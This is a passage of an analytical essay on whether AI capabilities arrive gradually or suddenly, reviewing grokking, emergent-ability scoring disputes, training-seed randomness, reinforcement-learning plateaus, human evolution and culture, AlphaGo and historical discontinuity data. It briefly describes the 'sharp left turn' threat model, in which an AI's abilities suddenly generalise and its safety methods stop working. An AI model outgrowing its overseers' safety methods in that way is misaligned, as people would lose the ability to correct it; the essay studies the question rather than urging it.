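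Once they knew the five speeds, Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network did using only the five circles' contribution to its output, and how badly it did on its own training examples without that contribution. Over the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its examples and made no use of the circles. Over the next 8,000 passes, its results on unseen sums did not improve, but the circles alone gave better and better answers, and the network came to depend on them even for the sums it had memorised. Test performance leapt only after that, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes. By then the method was already in place, and weight decay, a routine part of training that keeps weights small, was removing the memorised answers.

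So for thousands of passes the network contained most of a general method for addition, and no ordinary exam could have detected it. This is good evidence that a sudden rise in a score can follow a gradual change inside the network. It is much weaker evidence that developers will see such rises coming, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which five speeds to look for. They acknowledge that their measures could not have predicted when the rise would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on the internal workings of networks, indicates that researchers still typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. It also reports that researchers can cause or eliminate the delay by changing the size of the initial weights.

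### Were the jumps in large models an effect of scoring?

Language models seemed to show the same pattern on a much larger scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. This definition compares finished models of different scales, rather than one model at different points in training. For a while, the paper's findings were the main empirical support for the idea that greater scale could abruptly change what AI can do.

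A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose five models, each larger than the last, multiply five-digit numbers whose products have ten digits. Each model gets each digit right with the probability in the second column, independently of the other digits. One examiner gives credit only for a perfect answer, and another counts the wrong digits.

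| Model | Chance of getting a digit right | Perfect answers | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| B | 65% | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| C | 75% | 5.6% | 2.5 |
| D | 85% | 20% | 1.5 |
| E | 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

The last column falls by one digit each time, so an examiner who had seen only A, B and C could have predicted E. The column of perfect answers follows the same formula as a chain of ten steps, and there the ability seems to appear with D. A short exam would mislead the examiner further. Model A would most likely get none of a hundred questions right, and the examiner would conclude that it could not multiply at all.

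Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on adding four-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. As the models got larger, performance jumped when they required an exact answer but improved smoothly when they counted the errors. A test with many more questions showed that even the smaller models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, one that required an exact match and one that gave full marks or none for a multiple-choice answer.

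This was a useful correction, but a jump that comes from all-or-nothing marking can still be real. If a payroll clerk gets one digit wrong in every account number, none of the staff get paid, just as when last month's clerk got four digits wrong. A program that crashes on its second line and a proof with a false lemma fail in much the same way. For all-or-nothing tasks like these, the exact-match column measures practical capability, while the smooth column measures a skill that isn't useful by itself. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that skill rises more smoothly with scale than it had appeared to, but they left open how practical capability rises with skill, and their own formula makes that relation steep.

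A forecaster can use their result to calculate from the smooth measure when the useful one will rise, though this works less well than the table suggests. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined word unscrambling, where larger models suddenly begin to give exact answers. It reports that an error count of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues recommend improved steadily at first, then went flat, and tracked exact answers too poorly to predict them. Multiplication is a fairly easy case for this method because each correct digit is part of the correct answer, whereas a scrambled word with half its letters in place may be no closer to a solution.

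Some jumps remained even when scoring was not all-or-nothing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout training on two broad exams, one in English and one in Chinese, and plotted their scores against how well they predicted ordinary text. Scores stayed flat until prediction reached a certain quality, then rose. The same pattern appeared when the paper measured the probability that a model assigned to the right answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argued that the dispute depends on what counts as mastering a task as well as on the form of the metric.

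### The luck of the starting weights

Both sides of that dispute usually relied on a single training run at each size. But each run starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed, and a different seed gives a different network. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the networks fell into two clusters, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between.

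As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded grew gradually. Suppose that, over many runs, this share rises by twenty points with each increase in size, from 10% at the first size to 90% at the fifth. A developer who trains only one network per size might see failure at the first two sizes and success at the next three, and report that the ability emerged at the third. Another developer with the same data and design may see it emerge at the fourth, or see it appear at one size and disappear at the next. The jump is real for each network, but the size at which it appears depends partly on chance.

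Zhao and colleagues checked whether the scoring had produced the two clusters, but the clusters remained when the measure was continuous. There was also a true threshold. Networks with one layer added numbers of familiar length perfectly but never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. Success became possible with three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. So the scale at which people notice an ability may be a poor guide to the scale at which it first becomes possible.

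Nobody can afford hundreds of training runs of a frontier model, so Zhao and colleagues used a language model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last layers with random weights 80 times, each time retraining it on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the copies scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all of them reached the higher group. For a model three times as large, 10% was enough. The groups differed mostly in whether a model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format. The experiment is therefore decent evidence about how abilities appear but rather poor evidence about reasoning. It also suggests that some well-known jumps in ability may have had similarly mundane causes.

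Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same randomness inside single runs. They examined Pythia, a family of open language models with published snapshots from throughout training, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One test was to continue a list of numbers that had started to repeat. Some of the small models never learned to do this. Those that did learned it at widely different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In the example they plot, the probability of the correct next number stayed tiny, then rose sharply between two consecutive snapshots, 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

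Baherwani and colleagues also identified what had changed. At many places in a transformer, attention patterns determine which earlier words it draws on for each word. The researchers copied the patterns at 16 of these places from the snapshot just after the jump into the snapshot just before it, and the older network then performed the task nearly as well as the newer one. The older network had therefore lacked little besides the right attention patterns. Of these experiments, this one most closely matches the argument that a nearly complete mind can be useless until it gains its last part. But the two snapshots were close together, so the experiment doesn't show how long the other parts had been in place.

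### Hundreds of steps with almost no reward

All these networks learned by prediction. Plateaus in reinforcement learning have a simpler cause. A model that fails every attempt receives no reward to learn from.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a problem that a model could not solve at all. They adapted Manufactoria, a browser game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories, so that no model could have seen a solution during its earlier training, and asked for programs that accept any tape containing a given sequence of colours. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the problems in 128 tries each. The training then went as follows:

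- With a reward only for programs that passed every test, the model learned nothing.
- With a reward for the share of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no program passing all its tests.
- Back on the strict reward from that point, it stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The earlier discussion of practice left open whether a gain that good practice makes possible also arrives suddenly. Here it plainly did. Sun and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. That may be right, but a steadier process could produce much the same curve. Every success makes the next one more likely, so a success rate that starts very low may grow exponentially. Suppose it starts at 0.002% and doubles every 50 steps, without the model discovering anything in particular. It takes 450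 steps to reach 1%, then fewer than 300 more to pass 50%. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring the success rate during the plateau and plotting it on a logarithmic scale. This takes a great many samples, because at the 768 attempts per training step that Sun and colleagues used, a model with a success rate of 0.01% succeeds only about once every 13 steps.

Rewarding partial progress does not always enable a model to start learning. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model to find paths through a graph, a task at which it initially never succeeded. They tried denser rewards, incentives for variety and better ways of working out which steps deserved credit, but none of these helped. When they mixed easier versions of the problem into the training, the model eventually solved the hard version without any change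 to the learning algorithm.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a theory of when such training goes smoothly. They analyse a small transformer that can already carry out each single step and must learn to chain the steps together, with a reward only for the final result. If it trains only on long chains, it gets almost no guidance at the start. If it trains on a mixture of lengths, it learns the short chains first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable. The reward rises smoothly when the ratio between successive lengths is small, because the model begins to learn each length before progress on the previous one stalls. When the ratio is large, the model masters one length, plateaus, and then jumps. The same contrast appeared when they trained models to multiply numbers of various lengths. Progress was steady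 when the mixture included every length, but when it included only a few widely spaced lengths, the models took a long time to solve the longer multiplications and then did so abruptly, or never solved them.

I think this is the most informative recent result on whether AI takeoff would be gradual or sudden, although its theory covers a much simpler network than any in commercial use.

Whether a network acquires reasoning abilities suddenly may depend as much on its training problems as on the network itself. A developer with tasks at every level of difficulty should see reasoning improve gradually. A gap in difficulty between tasks could hide a jump, and such gaps seem most likely in work like original research, where a result may take months and there is little to grade along the way.

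### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

As language models grow, their average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve called a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size cuts the error by about the same factor. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains how overall performance could improve this steadily even if networks pick up single skills abruptly. It does so by supposing that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, that a network either has or lacks, and that the network learns the most frequently used pieces first.

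Suppose that the second most common skill is needed a quarter as often as the most common one, the third a ninth as often, and so on, and that a network errs whenever it needs a skill it lacks. With the ten most common skills, it errs in about 5.8% of cases, with the first hundred in 0.6%, and with the first thousand in 0.06%. Although the network acquires each skill in one jump, its total error falls about tenfold for every tenfold increase in the number of skills.

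Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial data. For real language models, they sorted predictions into apparent skills and found tentative evidence that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the required pattern. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that this account predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast error falls with more training steps. Some of its details are therefore probably wrong, but a smooth curve can still hide any number of sudden gains, as with the average over tasks of different lengths.

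That makes the curve a poor way to detect an important jump. In the example, the thousandth skill comes up about once in 1.6 million predictions, so learning it makes no visible difference to the average. How often a skill comes up in ordinary text has little to do with how useful it is. For example, the ability to notice a flaw in an experimental design is valuable in a laboratory, even though it rarely comes up in web pages.

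### From single skills to general reasoning

These experiments would give Yudkowsky's view much support only if the jumps were broad as well as sudden, with either many skills appearing together or one new skill making many others possible.

There is little sign that skills appear together. Baherwani and colleagues trained a network on sixteen parities at once in an artificial version of the parity task, and it learned them at different times, in an order that changed with the random seed. Sun and colleagues tested how far learning spreads, using programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Models trained on some versions could handle harder ones and new combinations of familiar features. They did much worse when the test required a qualitatively different idea, such as recognising starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path forever. A model that had acquired a general core of reasoning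 should have done better on that kind of test.

The case for one skill that unlocks many is somewhat better. A Pythia model continues a repeated list using attention patterns that let it copy from earlier text, which is useful in nearly everything a language model does. Baherwani and colleagues cite earlier work in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the text at hand, also emerged within a short window of training. That ability is broad, but it only lets a model use patterns it has just been shown, which falls well short of deep reasoning. A closer candidate is the "aha moment" that people have described in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues compare this moment to the jumps in their theory, but it would count as a general jump only if success on many unrelated kinds of problem rose at the same time.

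Researchers could test for this with existing snapshots and fairly little compute. They would score several hundred unrelated skills at every snapshot, for every seed, and count how many appear within the same thousand steps. A few coincidences would not be significant. If a third of the skills appeared together in run after run, researchers would next look for the component those skills share, copy it into the snapshot before the jump, and see how many of the skills came with it. The Pythia models are too small to show much deep reasoning, so a negative result would leave the question open for larger models, and only the developers of those models have the snapshots needed to settle it.

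## Do human evolution and human ability show a threshold?

The networks that researchers can analyze in detail are too small to reason deeply, so the best-known evidence that general reasoning can arrive abruptly comes from biology. People and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution. People have since built cities and walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees use stone hammers and catch termites with sticks. If a modest change to the brain made that much difference to what a species could do, a modest improvement in an AI might do the same. Tallinn called this the first piece of evidence for the pit, and he largely accepted it.

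The biological change does look modest. The human brain is about 1,350 cubic centimetres, roughly three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) estimated that it has about 86 billion neurons, the number she would expect in any primate brain that size. Her estimate for chimpanzees is about 28 billion. *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025) reports that the two genomes are about 98.6% identical where biologists can align them. They differ at 44 million letters of DNA, or about 22 million mutations in each lineage, and most of these mutations had no effect on survival. Nobody knows how many of the rest altered the brain, so the percentage is a poor measure of how much the mind changed.

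Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that, somewhere among the possible designs for a mind, a small change brings a great many new abilities at once. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time and keeps those that help with the life an animal already leads. Yet the brains that helped our ancestors chip stone and outwit one another also enabled people, much later, to build nuclear power stations.

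Comparing people with living chimpanzees makes the change look more abrupt than it was, because the species in between died out. Rounded figures from fossils and archaeology fill in some of the gap:

| Years ago | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) | New achievement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 450 | Sharp stone flakes |
| 1.7 million | 600–900 | Handaxes |
| 300,000 | 1,400 | Stone points fixed to spears |
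| 12,000 | 1,400 | Farming |
| 5,000 | 1,350 | Writing |
| 57 | 1,350 | A landing on the Moon |

Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and Process in Hominin Brain Size Evolution Are Scale-Dependent*, found that average hominin brain size rose gradually over about three million years. Achievement did not keep pace. Toolmakers kept making handaxes for more than a million years while brains grew by half or more, and nearly every achievement in the bottom half of the table came after brains had stopped growing.

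### Did individual minds cross a threshold?

Someone who believes in a threshold of individual reasoning can explain the delay by saying that the last necessary ability might have appeared around 300,000 years ago, but its effects depended on knowledge that took many lifetimes to gather. Yudkowsky once suggested, only as an illustration, that adding some reflection to the perception, concepts, and memory for events and skills that a chimpanzee already has might produce a human mind.

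A simpler version of the argument attributes the leap to size. If tripling the number of neurons accounts for the difference between a chimpanzee and a person, and an AI developer can triple the size of a network in a few months, a comparable leap might be one training run away. But GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, which is over four triplings. Yudkowsky fairly remarked that many abilities seemed to click into place together between the two, but the change was nothing like four repetitions of the step from chimpanzee to human. A defender could say that a tripling matters only near the threshold and that GPT-3 was well below it, but nobody can check this without knowing where the threshold is.

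Brain size is also an unreliable guide to ability across species. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours. *Quantitative Relationships in Delphinid Neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) estimated that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the outer part of the brain most associated with thought in people. That is roughly twice the human number.

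AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* raises another difficulty for the argument from size. If extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would have bought it long before they came close to AGI, leaving little cheap improvement for the end. This seems right as long as the gains are visible early, but they would not be if developers already have the unused surplus that Ruthenis assumes.

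### What culture adds

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance mostly to cumulative culture, the knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to. One of his cases is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers ate the same fern that local people lived on, but prepared it differently and wasted away. Although they had human brains and a strong motive to reason well, they didn't know the local recipe, which nobody would be likely to work out alone in a few weeks.

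Experiments with children support the same conclusion. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. This is good evidence that a talent for learning from others appears early in human development, but weaker evidence against a threshold in individual reasoning, which might appear only in older children.

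Culture could also produce a threshold, even if individual minds improve gradually. Suppose each person who knows a skill tries to teach it to two others. If each pupil has a 45% chance of learning it properly, each skilled person passes it to 0.9 others on average, and a hundred skilled people dwindle to about twelve in twenty generations. At 55%, the average is 1.1, and the hundred grow to more than six hundred. A slight gain in each pupil's ability to learn can therefore let skills that used to die out survive and combine, which changes what the whole species can accumulate.

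Work by Lewis and Laland, which Ngo discusses in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, suggests a more gradual increase. Raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the average number of times people pass it on before someone gets it wrong. The same arithmetic applies to the accuracy of each step in a chain of reasoning.

By 2021 Ngo had concluded that a sharp cultural shift caused part of the human leap, and that no such shift would occur when developers train AIs. A language model learns from the written record of human culture from the start, so it doesn't suddenly gain access to that record later. Yudkowsky replied that AI would have advantages that people lacked. Human brains cannot merge, but a developer might run more and more of an AI, which he compared to "communication between humans, but squared". Ngo answered that it was quite hard at the time to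 put more computation into a network while it was running. Reasoning models have since made that much easier, so this reply has dated badly, though his point about culture has not.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, used the cultural explanation to argue against the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become general and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Brains learn throughout life, while genes change a little between generations. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, but in most animals the result is lost at death. Even if human culture preserves only one part in ten thousand of this learning, it still changes about 100,000 times faster than genes do. By his account, humans leapt ahead because culture quite suddenly began to preserve learning that had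 previously been almost entirely lost between generations.

AI developers have no waste on that scale to eliminate. They do train each new model from scratch, but each uses much more computation than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest. Reusing all of that work would save some computation, but it would not speed up progress 100,000-fold.

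The 100,000 figure is loose, because it treats one update in a brain as equal to one change in a species' genes, and because Pope chose the one-in-ten-thousand figure for illustration. Other animals also learn from one another. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers, and neighbouring groups have different customs. But the mechanism is plausible, and it explains why the leap came so late in the growth of the brain. A threshold of individual reasoning explains that timing only with an added delay. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, through AIs that do AI research or seek out their own training data, but he expects either to bring a smaller relative jump than culture did.

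### Propeller planes and jet engines

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) attributed the leap to a change in what natural selection favored. A chimpanzee gains almost nothing from being slightly better at science or technology, so selection could leave simple improvements in those abilities unused for millions of years. Even among people, passing on knowledge barely benefits the individual, although it benefits the group enormously. Once selection began to favor these abilities, they could improve very fast. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems all along, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise much more steadily.

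When Tallinn said he did not understand this argument, Yudkowsky explained it with an analogy to aircraft. In the analogy, evolution selected for other things and produced something so sophisticated that a few alterations turned it into a jet engine. There were no cruder engines before it because no animal had needed to fly fast. A human industry makes money from speed at every stage, so it builds propeller planes long before it can build jets. Tallinn replied that driving fast towards a cliff doesn't cushion the fall, though he suspected that this was not the best version of Christiano's case.

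Yudkowsky accepted a weak form of the argument. He compared GPT-3 to a paper aeroplane, and thought it obvious why biology could never have produced such a system. But he did not accept that moderately capable AI would transform the economy before anyone built a far more capable system, because he thought regulation limits growth more than a lack of inventions does. He also objected that Christiano had not explained how ability grows as design improves. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. To expect AI to be different, one has to suppose that a mind between chimpanzees and humans could be general enough to be very useful but not general enough to set off runaway improvement.

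Since 2021, companies have found many paying customers for language models that still fail at much ordinary work. Christiano's argument predicted such intermediate products, which evolution never produced, so their success supports his view. It doesn't rule out a later discovery that would raise capability abruptly, just as the existence of propeller planes was not evidence against jets.

Ngo's essay tests the argument by asking why other animals never developed much culture. He considers three explanations and gives each a rough probability of being the most important:

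- Advanced culture is of little use to a species with less than human ability in other respects (40%).
- It would be useful, but selection does not reward it directly (45%).
- It is too complicated for such a species to acquire (15%).

Only the second explanation supports Christiano. The first and third imply that a skill can become useful, or learnable, quite abruptly once others are in place, which could happen to an AI whatever its developers want. Ngo also had some doubts about the second explanation. Chimpanzees do evolve other behaviour that helps their relatives, and proto-language could have begun in the same way, even though language is hard for selection to start because it needs a listener as well as a speaker.

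Ngo was more doubtful that developers would avoid evolution's oversights, giving only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after *Perceptrons*, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, set out the limits of the simplest ones. An overlooked idea may have a larger effect when developers finally adopt it, if its value grows with the computing power available. If ideas and computing power instead substitute for each other, steady growth in computing power will keep progress smooth between new ideas. Ngo's best guess was that AI had moved from substitution towards ideas gaining value with computing power, which would make the effects of late discoveries more abrupt.

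A commenter on Ngo's essay objects to his starting point, arguing that simple changes that make chimpanzees better at culture obviously exist, since humans evolved. The commenter asks instead whether human engineers would miss such changes, which is a better question. Unlike natural selection, developers can look at people and see which abilities to aim for, though Ngo notes that this example has not yet taught them how human intelligence works.

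### Why did people stay near the edge?

Tallinn asked why, if the edge where self-improvement takes hold were very sharp, people came so close to it and then stopped for at least ten thousand generations. He could imagine a sharper edge, where evolution itself made most of the progress toward superintelligence. Instead, the genome stayed roughly the same for about 100,000 years while people accumulated the knowledge they needed to build new minds. He thought this put an upper limit on how sharp the edge could be.

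Yudkowsky gave three possible answers, depending on the timescale. Natural selection may have run out of improvements to favour before people became capable enough to make further progress easy. People who invent something like science may capture too little of its value to push humanity much further. Or people may not have stopped at all, and building AGI is how they cross the threshold.

Anatomy gives the first answer some support. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a larger head makes birth more dangerous, so brains might have stopped growing even if further growth would have made people much cleverer, whereas data centres have neither problem. The third answer rests mostly on how short 100,000 years is, at under 2% of the time since the split from chimpanzees. Tallinn objected that selection would strongly favour a superintelligence that made copies of itself.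 But selection could have produced one only if each small step on the way had also been an advantage.

So the pause counts against the idea that a mind just past some threshold can quickly redesign itself. Humans evidently have whatever science requires, but for nearly all of their history they could not change their own design at all. The pause counts much less against a threshold beyond which knowledge accumulates. Yudkowsky himself thought a critical last part of the human leap was that people began to increase their food supply, which the savanna had limited. More food supported more people, and so more inventors, even if no one reasoned any better.

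### How wide is the human range?

A related argument for sudden change is that the least able adult and Einstein might be almost side by side on a scale from a mouse to a superintelligence, since they have nearly the same brain. An AI that improved at a steady rate would then pass from one to the other very quickly, so observers would have little warning between an AI that seemed dim and one that outclassed everybody.

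*Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* contrasts this argument with data that Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected on games. Programs took decades to progress from the level of a human beginner to surpassing the best players. The figures below for draughts, chess and Go come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (all 2020). AI Impacts also examined StarCraft, a video game, and ImageNet, a test of naming what is in a photograph.

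| Task | Range | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet | Untrained to trained person | 3 |

These figures are strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim that the human range is too narrow to notice. But the claim is about differences between brains, and much of the distance between a beginner and a champion comes from practice. The chess ratings in Grace's data run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882 for the highest rating on record, so programs gained an average of about 42 points a year while crossing that range. If people who had all trained seriously for years differed by 800 points, programs would have crossed that narrower range in about nineteen years, which is still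 far from sudden. Progress in game programs also depended on faster computers, and a wide human range in chess does not imply a wide range in science.

Ngo argued from the range that if systems without much general intelligence can do some science but stall before matching the best scientists, their limit must fall between an ordinary person and Einstein. That would be an odd coincidence if the gap is as small as Yudkowsky believes. Yudkowsky answered that he expected the limit to lie below the ordinary person. He granted that the range was a little wider than he used to think, but thought AI was crossing it faster in newer fields, as it had in Go compared with chess.

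He had a reason to expect small differences in ability to produce large differences in achievement. People began doing science very recently, and he thought it plausible that only a few exceptional individuals could do it at first. If only the least able tenth of humanity had existed, science might have appeared far later or never. That would place one threshold, the ability to invent science, inside the human range. But many people who could not have invented science learned to use its methods once the inventors had written them down.

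### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Go is the most disputed case. In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Around the new year of 2017, a later version won sixty online games against leading professionals without a loss.

Christiano measured the progress in stones, where one stone is a handicap equal to about 230 points of Elo, the rating system used for chess. He said that programs had improved by about a stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and he considered the version that beat Fan Hui roughly on schedule. He first put DeepMind's later programs about five years ahead of the nearest competition, but then revised his estimate. The strongest was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which at the old rate of some 200 points a year was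 sixteen years' progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings, his best guess was that DeepMind had reached that level ten years early.

Yudkowsky doubted the part of this account that describes smooth progress. He asked why skilled forecasters gave AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee if the graphs had shown that computers were about to beat the best Go players. He suspected that people had chosen a measure afterwards that made the result look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before the match, which largely answers that suspicion. It doesn't explain why the forecasters were surprised, unless they hadn't looked at the graph.

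Both have a point, since they were describing different parts of the same rise. The program that reached the top of the human range was close to the earlier trend, but its successors were well above it. Christiano attributed much of the gain to effort. Very few people had worked on Go before, and DeepMind spent far more on engineering and computation than any earlier team. The jump would be smaller if progress were plotted against money or computation instead of time.

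Yudkowsky called Lee's single win the best argument he knew for a relatively slow takeoff. If the human range were tiny compared with the steps AI takes, a rapidly improving program should have gone from losing every game to winning every game, with hardly any chance of stopping at a level where a person could still sometimes beat it. A score of four to one corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, or just over a year of the earlier progress. Five games are too few to measure a lead precisely, and a score of three to two would have implied only 70 points. Still, AlphaGo clearly spent some time close to the best human level. That period was less reassuringly short, since within a year the best players had no realistic chance.

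### What one case can support

Christiano pointed out that how strongly the chimpanzee comparison supports a threshold depends on how likely the human leap would have been without one. Suppose somebody who has never heard of humans gives a 20% chance that reasoning has a sharp threshold, and that a threshold would make a leap like the human one certain. Without a threshold, the leap might still happen because natural selection had neglected the relevant abilities. If the chance of that were 50%, learning about humans should raise the 20% to 33%. If it were 5%, learning about humans should raise the 20% to 83%.

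Much of the disagreement is about that number. Christiano thinks neglect by natural selection is a natural explanation for the leap, so he learns little from the human case. Yudkowsky thinks such explanations deserve low probabilities, because people can invent one for any awkward fact. Pope says nobody should cite evolution at all if a known mechanism explains the leap and AI development lacks that mechanism. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every argument from precedent, since the causes always differ somewhat. The objection is sound, but it doesn't refute the cultural explanation. Given both culture and neglect as possible explanations, the chance of a human-style leap without a threshold in individual reasoning seems closer to one half than to one in twenty.

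Human evolution proves that natural selection can turn an ape into a species able to do science in a few million years. It is poor evidence of how easily such minds arise, because only a species that had made the leap could discuss it. People would find themselves with one example whether the leap was likely or extraordinarily rare. Elephants, crows and dolphins evolved considerable intelligence separately, but none of them built up a technology. Ngo suggested multicellular life and the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period as other leaps that evolution might have missed for a long time, but neither was a leap in reasoning.

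## Have measured AI capabilities risen smoothly or in jumps?

Human evolution is only one example of a leap, but there are many historical records of technological progress in which leaps would be visible. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) searched such records to find out how often a technology suddenly advances far beyond its earlier progress. That frequency provides a starting estimate for AI before considering evidence about AI itself.

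AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump in progress, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It then chose measures with historical data, calculated the earlier rate of progress, and expressed the size of each jump in years of progress at that rate. For example, if a measure growing by two units a year stands at 600, and an invention takes it to 800 five years later, that is a hundred years of progress in five, or a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred years "large". It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to leave no doubt that the new point lay outside it.

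A study of 38 historical trends found 88 jumps equivalent to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust, and those 14 came from ten events. Nuclear weapons produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per unit weight of explosive, while penicillin produced no ten-year jump in the trend of American deaths from syphilis. Neither of the two AI trends contained a ten-year jump. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition when AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom, won a contest in 2012, although the earlier trend there covered only two years.

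About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. That share overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain them and many of the records cover centuries. On average, they found one such jump per thousand years of record. The count also depends on how one extends a trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships jumped eleven times if one expects linear or exponential growth, but never by more than ten years' progress if one fits a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential.

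Measuring jumps in years of progress causes a further problem when the trend is as fast as AI's. METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the leading AI models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, a ten-year jump from GPT-4, whose horizon was 3.5 minutes, would have produced a model that completes tasks of about 24,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work. In its review of the arguments for a jump near AGI, AI Impacts wrote that it would expect more discontinuities if recent AI progress turned out to contain a substantial one, on a measure people had already been trying to improve. If a substantial discontinuity has to be worth ten years of progress, such evidence could hardly ever appear. A jump worth one or two years of AI progress would be enough to surprise a developer, so it makes more sense to look for jumps of that size.

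### What changed when models began to reason?

Late 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1, is the obvious place to look for a jump. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty interval.

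| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The best score rose by 12.7 points in the second half of 2024, a rate of about 26 points a year, and then by about 13 points a year over the next eighteen months. Taken alone, these figures suggest a jump followed by ordinary progress.

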